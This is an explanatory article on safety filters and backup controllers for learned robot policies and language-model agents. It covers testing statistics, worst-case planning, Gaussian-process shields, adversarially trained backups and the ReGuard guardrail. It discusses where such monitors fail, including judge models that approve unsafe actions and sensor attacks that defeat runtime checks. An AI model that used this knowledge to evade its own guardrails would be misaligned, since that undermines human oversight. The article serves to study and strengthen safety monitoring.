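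Engineers have no equally simple shortcut for testing a primary policy alone. To stage its failures, they would first have to know which situations cause them, and those may be spread across everything the robot does. With a backup, the situations that count as demands are the ones in which the switch activates it.

Very low target accident rates require a lot of testing, even with staged demands. At the same demand rate, a target of one accident per billion hours would require about 3 million staged successes from the backup. At two minutes each, that is 100,000 hours of testing. Engineers would have to run most of it in a simulator, and the result would then depend on the simulator's accuracy, just as a proof depends on its model.

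Tests that begin with a takeover also leave out accidents in which the switch fails to detect the danger and never calls the backup. Engineers can include some of these by staging the danger instead of the takeover, though they can stage only the dangers they think of. For example, they could place an obstacle in the robot's path, leave the primary in control, and count any collision with the obstacle as a failure.

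Finally, the staged demands have to resemble the real ones. If no kind of demand is more than ten times as likely in operation as in the tests, engineers can allow for the difference by running ten times as many tests. In the example with one demand per 1,000 hours, they would stage 30,000 demands instead of 3,000. This would take 1,000 hours, still far less than the 3 million hours needed to meet 3,000 real demands. Without a limit on the ratio, no number of staged successes is enough to show that the backup is reliable in operation.

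## What checks the backup when the model of the world is uncertain or learned?

Simulated tests and runtime checks both depend on a model of how the system moves. If the model is wrong, a checker can approve a recovery that will fail.

Suppose the checker for the braking car assumes that the car can brake at 5 m/s². At 20 m/s it predicts a stopping distance of 40 m, so it approves a plan to start braking 40 m from a stationary obstacle. But the road is icy, and the tyres can manage only 2 m/s². The car needs 100 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 15.5 m/s, with 60% of its original kinetic energy.

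Checking more often doesn't help. After one second of braking, the car should have slowed to 15 m/s but is still going 18 m/s, so the error is obvious. By then the obstacle is 21 m away, and stopping would take 81 m. The checker rejects every new braking plan, and the car continues with the stored plan, which already has the brakes fully on.

The same ice would also make a proved backup fail, so the problem isn't specific to learned ones. But engineers often train a backup because they can't describe the system well enough to design one, so they also lack a good model for checking its plans.

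### Planning for the worst case

The standard remedy is to put a limit on the model's error and approve a plan only if it is safe for every error within the limit. Let

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ) + dₜ, with |dₜ| ≤ D

where f is the model's prediction from state x and command u, d is the error, and D is the limit. The checker treats d as if an opponent chose the most harmful value at every step. If the real error never exceeds D, an approved plan works on the real system.

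Allowing for uncertainty makes the checker more cautious, and the caution grows faster than the uncertainty. If the car's braking may be up to 1 m/s² weaker than the expected 5 m/s², the checker has to allow 50 m to stop from 20 m/s. A shortfall of 2 m/s² requires 67 m, 3 requires 100 m and 4 requires 200 m. A car that always allows for ice has to start braking about 100 m from an obstacle, even on a dry road where 40 m would be enough.

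Engineers can avoid some of this caution by estimating the error during operation. *One Filter to Deploy Them All* (Lin, Peng and Bansal, 2024) does this for a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1. Its model describes only the robot's position and heading, so slipping and everything else the model omits count as error. The system compares where the model predicted the robot would be after two seconds with where it actually is. It discards the most extreme fifth of recent errors and uses the average and spread of the rest to set a limit on the error. A neural network uses this limit and a laser scan of the surroundings to predict the smallest clearance from obstacles that the robot could maintain in the worst case. If the predicted clearance is too small, a filter adjusts the robot's speed and turning.

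The network also makes errors. Lin and colleagues trained it on 1,000 random layouts of circular obstacles, for which a slower program had calculated the right answers. They then measured its errors on ten million samples from new layouts and added a safety margin. With a margin of 0.22 m, the network overestimates the clearance by more than the margin in at most 10% of cases. Reducing that limit to 1% requires a margin of 0.49 m, and reducing it to 0.1% requires 0.99 m. The worst-case clearance can't exceed the present clearance, so with a margin of 0.99 m even an accurate network would trigger the filter everywhere in a corridor less than about 2 m wide. Lin and colleagues chose 0.49 m.

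These percentages apply to situations drawn from the simulated layouts. The filter acts in a different mix of situations, so how well the percentages apply to real use depends on the density ratio between the two. The model's error is also estimated from recent data, which can miss a problem that hasn't yet affected the car's motion. For example, a car cruising at a steady speed on ice moves just as the model predicts, so the lack of grip doesn't show up in the estimate until the driver or the backup brakes.

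### A simple backup with learned dynamics

Another option is to learn the model from data while keeping the backup simple, as in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*. The model is a Gaussian process, which predicts the next change in the system's state from similar recorded cases. Each prediction has an average and a spread, and the spread grows as the current case becomes less like the recorded ones.

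The backup is a linear controller with a base set that engineers have worked out beforehand. When the method checks whether the backup could still recover after the primary's next action, each predicted step is an ellipsoid of likely states instead of a single state. All the ellipsoids must lie within the allowed states, and the last one within the base set. The risks εₜ that engineers accept at each step add up:

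P(violation within T steps) ≤ ε₀ + ε₁ + … + ε_T

For a simulated hopping robot, the researchers accepted a risk of 1 in 10,000 per step over 1,000 steps, so the theorem allows up to a 10% chance of a violation. If the risk per step stays constant, the bound eventually becomes useless as the steps add up. Engineers can cover unlimited operation by shrinking the permitted risk over time, but then the check must get steadily stricter.

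The theorem assumes that the backup stays in the base set, that the dynamics are smooth, that the model's stated uncertainty covers its true error with high probability, and that the predictions are close to a normal distribution. The researchers tested the last assumption with 5,000 samples per step. The predictions mostly passed for a cart balancing a pole, but failed at most of the later steps in the obstacle-avoidance tasks. Those samples came from the learned model, so even a pass would not show that the model matches the real system.

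The proof also has a gap. The method sizes each ellipsoid with a formula that is correct for a single variable. With four state variables, an ellipsoid meant to leave out 1 predicted state in 10,000 leaves out about 1 in 130. Many of the omitted states may still be safe, so the true risk could be far lower than 1 in 130, but the proof relies on the figure of 1 in 10,000.

By the end of training, the system had no violations in any of ten simulated tasks, though it had some earlier, before the model had enough data to be well calibrated. On one obstacle course, a standard method that penalises violations scored 34.2 points but broke the limits in every episode, while the shielded system scored 22.9 and never broke them.

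The hopping robot stayed safe because the backup took over at every step. It kept its balance for the full 1,000 steps but earned nothing for moving forward. The researchers suggest that such systems may need richer or learned backups that can recover from more states. The check would then require much more computation, because the method can calculate the ellipsoids quickly only when the backup is linear. With a neural backup, it would have to simulate random samples instead. Showing with 99% confidence that the risk is at most 1 in 10,000 would take about 46,000 simulated recoveries without a failure before every decision.

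This design needs no trust in the primary and little in the backup, but it does need trust in the learned model and the base set. Engineers can test the model more easily than they could test a learned backup, since every step of operation gives them a prediction to compare with the outcome. However, the most important predictions are about what happens while the backup is in control, and ordinary operation may give engineers few chances to check those. Constructing the base set also requires some prior knowledge of the dynamics. For the hopping robot, the researchers derived the controller from the simulator's behaviour near the upright position.

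### Backups trained against an adversary

Gaussian processes become expensive beyond about 20 state variables, and legged robots often have more. For these, researchers can train the backup in a simulator against an adversary, a second network that learns to make it fail. Let m(π, d) be the smallest safety margin during an attempt with backup π and adversary d, with negative values meaning failure. Training looks for the backup that achieves

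max over π of min over d of m(π, d)

If the adversary found the true minimum margin and it was still positive, the backup would survive anything the adversary could do in that simulator. But a learned adversary may miss the minimum, and the margin it finds is then larger than the true worst case. A passed test therefore gives only an upper bound on the worst-case margin, while a guarantee needs a lower bound. A failed test does prove that the backup can fail in that simulator.

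Suppose a robot falls only when a push from the left is followed 0.3 seconds later by a push from the right. An adversary that has learned to push steadily from the left will never trigger the fall. Gradual improvement may not lead it to the right sequence either, because a badly timed second push does no more harm than none. If the adversary never finds the sequence, the robot passes every test despite the weakness.

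*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses MAGICS, a method that trains a backup, an adversary and a safety critic together. It converges to a local solution, where neither the backup nor the adversary can gain from a small change in its behaviour, so a very different attack might still succeed. The paper cites gameplay filters as another use of adversarial training for robots that face hostile opponents.

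Two four-legged Unitree Go2 robots played a touchdown game on a field of 5.2 by 3 metres. In the symmetric version, each tried to reach the other's line first. In the attack and defence version, one tried to reach a line before time ran out and the other tried to stop it. A robot lost immediately if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. The filter looked for the action closest to the primary's proposal that the critic rated as safe, and called the backup if it found none.

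Wu and colleagues trained one primary with the filter in place and four by other methods. They then tested those four with and without the same filter. The table shows the share of simulated games in which the robot committed no safety violation.

| How the primary learned | Symmetric, no filter | Symmetric, filter | Attack and defence, no filter | Attack and defence, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
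| With the filter in place | – | 90.0% | – | 87.9% |
| Episode ends at a violation | 84.2% | 87.6% | 69.7% | 69.1% |
| Fixed penalty for violations | 75.9% | 89.2% | 68.9% | 76.6% |
| Adjustable penalty | 69.1% | 91.5% | 67.6% | 75.7% |
| Limit on average violations | 65.3% | 84.3% | 46.9% | 71.4% |

A perfect filter would keep every primary safe in any game that began from a recoverable position. This one usually helped, but how much depended on the primary. In attack and defence, 12% of games were unsafe with the primary that had trained with the filter, compared with 23% to 31% with the others. For one of these, the filter made no difference on average, although the results varied widely between training runs. Wu and colleagues explain that primaries trained without the filter repeatedly propose unsafe actions in some states. Engineers who change the primary therefore can't rely on the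 filter's earlier record, although they could with a proved backup.

The robot also played against a person, whose tactics had not appeared in training. It stayed safe in eight of ten trials as attacker and nine of ten as defender, and achieved its goal in seven trials in each role. That is impressive for a robot under deliberate pressure, but with only ten trials per role, the true rate of safety failures could be as high as 51% as attacker or 39% as defender, at 95% confidence.

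Here engineers have to trust the simulator, the critic, the strength of the adversary and the sensors. Trackers on the robot and the human supplied both positions, and an adversary that controls only the opponent cannot expose a tracking fault. Wu and colleagues leave guarantees for imperfect filters as an open question.

### Guardrails that recover instead of refusing

In a language-model agent, a language model chooses actions, such as clicking a button on a website. Developers often add a guardrail, a program that checks the model's output and blocks anything that looks dangerous. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, point out that blocking an action can itself cause harm. If an agent is steering a car towards an obstacle at high speed, refusing to steer leads to a crash.

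Their guardrail, ReGuard, replaces a risky action with a safer one. It is a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, further trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator. The designers define a margin ℓ that is negative after a failure, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle or the money left in a budget. The model learns a score Q for taking action a when the situation has the text description z:

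Q(z, a) = (1 − γ) × ℓ(s′) + γ × min{ℓ(s′), max over a′ of Q(z′, a′)}

Here s′ is the next state, z′ is its description, and γ is 0.99. If γ were 1, the score would be the smallest margin from then on, assuming the agent took the best actions after a. An action that made a crash ten steps later unavoidable would already have a negative score. Setting γ slightly below 1 makes training converge.

The guardrail uses the same score to decide when to intervene and to choose the backup action. It allows an action with a positive score and otherwise substitutes the action with the highest score. As in Recovery RL, an error in the score can therefore make both decisions wrong.

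In the driving test, a simulated car moved at constant speed past two obstacles. At each step the model read a description of the car's position and chose to steer left, steer right or go straight. The designers also trained the model to reach the end of the track, so it could drive by itself. The table compares it with other policies driving alone.

| Policy | Reached the end safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
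| Safety policy with the exact state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Language model trained to copy that policy | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Language model trained on another model's safety ratings | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard had trained for 66 hours on this task, while GPT-5 and GPT-4o had no training for it. The obstacles also stayed in fixed positions, so the result does not show how ReGuard would drive on a different track.

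ReGuard was weakest at predicting whether its own recovery would work. It predicted almost perfectly whether the best available policy could keep the car safe, but it flagged only 56% of the actions that would lead to a failure its own recovery could not prevent. A switch has to be based on the set of states from which the backup taking over can recover, and that set is smaller than an ideal driver's.

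The timing of the switch to the backup mattered as much as the quality of the recovery. Pandya and colleagues trained a conventional guardrail to flag any action that would cause a crash at the next step, and paired it with the language model that had copied the safety policy. That model reached the end in 81.9% of runs when it drove throughout, but as a backup it barely improved the agent's success rate because the guardrail switched to it too late. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three agents it protected, without being retrained for each.

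In another test, the guardrail could only advise a driver, played by a second language model. Failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4%, or from 67.8% to 57.1% when the driver listened only to advice that seemed urgent. The guardrail's prompt included the correct steering action, so most of the remaining difficulty was getting the driver to follow it. Relying on a backup that acts through a person therefore also means trusting that person to act on its advice.

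The e-commerce test gave the agent a full shopping cart, a budget of $50 and a limited time to remove items before checkout. ReGuard brought the cart under budget in seven of eight cases. The same model without the extra training did so in five, and GPT-4o did so in seven. Eight cases are too few to separate these results with confidence.

### Checking an agent without equations of motion

The shopping task didn't need a learned guardrail. If the agent may remove at most five items, a short program can remove the five most expensive. If the total is still too high, no other choice of five would have worked. A program can also check any proposed cart by adding up the prices. Even when an agent's world has no equations of motion, ordinary software can sometimes calculate outcomes exactly, such as whether an action would exceed a spending limit or violate access permissions.

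For other actions, a copy of the system can take the place of a model. Before changing a database, an agent could make the change on a copy, where a program checks the result. This works only for the parts of the world that engineers can copy, so it does not show how a customer will respond to an email or what another company's server will do with an order.

Engineers can also give an agent a base set by design. The shopping task was hard partly because checkout happened after a fixed time. If the shop held every order until the customer confirmed it, doing nothing would be a safe fallback, at least when the customer didn't urgently need the goods.

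The driving results are discouraging for using another language model as the checker, even though it can read any plan. A model trained to copy the correct safety policy succeeded in 81.9% of runs, but one trained on a language model's ratings of whether each action was safe succeeded in only 44.4%. When Pandya and colleagues asked general models to judge actions directly, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning rejected nearly all the safe ones, while Llama-3.1-70B approved nearly all the unsafe ones. Newer models with more time to reason may do better, but their judgements would still need testing against real outcomes.

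When no program can calculate or simulate the outcome, the remaining check is statistical evidence. Pandya and colleagues offer no formal guarantee for ReGuard, but suggest conformal prediction, which Lin and colleagues used to set their margins. It adjusts a threshold until errors on a fresh set of examples are rare enough. The examples need known outcomes and must resemble the situations in which the guardrail will act, so the technique has the same limits as other forms of testing. Pandya and colleagues say many kinds of agent still lack simulators with reliable outcomes.

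### Unfamiliar conditions and invisible danger

Lin and colleagues say that earlier learned filters often fail to keep robots safe outside their training conditions. Their example is Agile But Safe, whose safety estimate depends on the walking policy it trained with and does not adjust for slipping. Lin and colleagues are arguing for a new design, so this is not neutral evidence. But the touchdown game also supports their claim, as does the test by Shithil and Liu, whose critic missed many more dangers in unfamiliar conditions.

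That critic already estimated its own uncertainty, which is the usual remedy for unfamiliar conditions. Uncertainty estimates work best when the unfamiliar condition shows up in the inputs. If a car has never driven faster than 20 m/s, a Gaussian process gives a wide spread of predictions at 30 m/s, so the check blocks the primary from reaching that speed.

Ice is different because the model's spread can be narrow even when its prediction is wrong. The car may have braked from 20 m/s thousands of times on dry roads, so the model predicts a deceleration of 5 m/s² with a narrow spread. If no input describes the road surface, the model makes the same prediction on ice. More data from dry roads would only narrow the spread. The engineers need either a sensor that detects ice or a limit on error that allows for it.

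The problem is worse if someone interferes with the sensors. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) notes that existing guarantees assume the monitor sees either the true state or an estimate whose errors are random and measurable, and that an attacker's errors are neither random nor measurable.

A correct warning is useful only if the system can then do something safe. If the switch calls a learned backup because the situation is unfamiliar, it is probably unfamiliar to the backup too. The Gaussian-process method avoids this by checking before the primary acts, while a recovery to the base set is still predictable. A system that detects its uncertainty only after leaving familiar conditions needs a backup that doesn't depend on those conditions. Cutting the motors works for a slow robot but not for the car on the ice.
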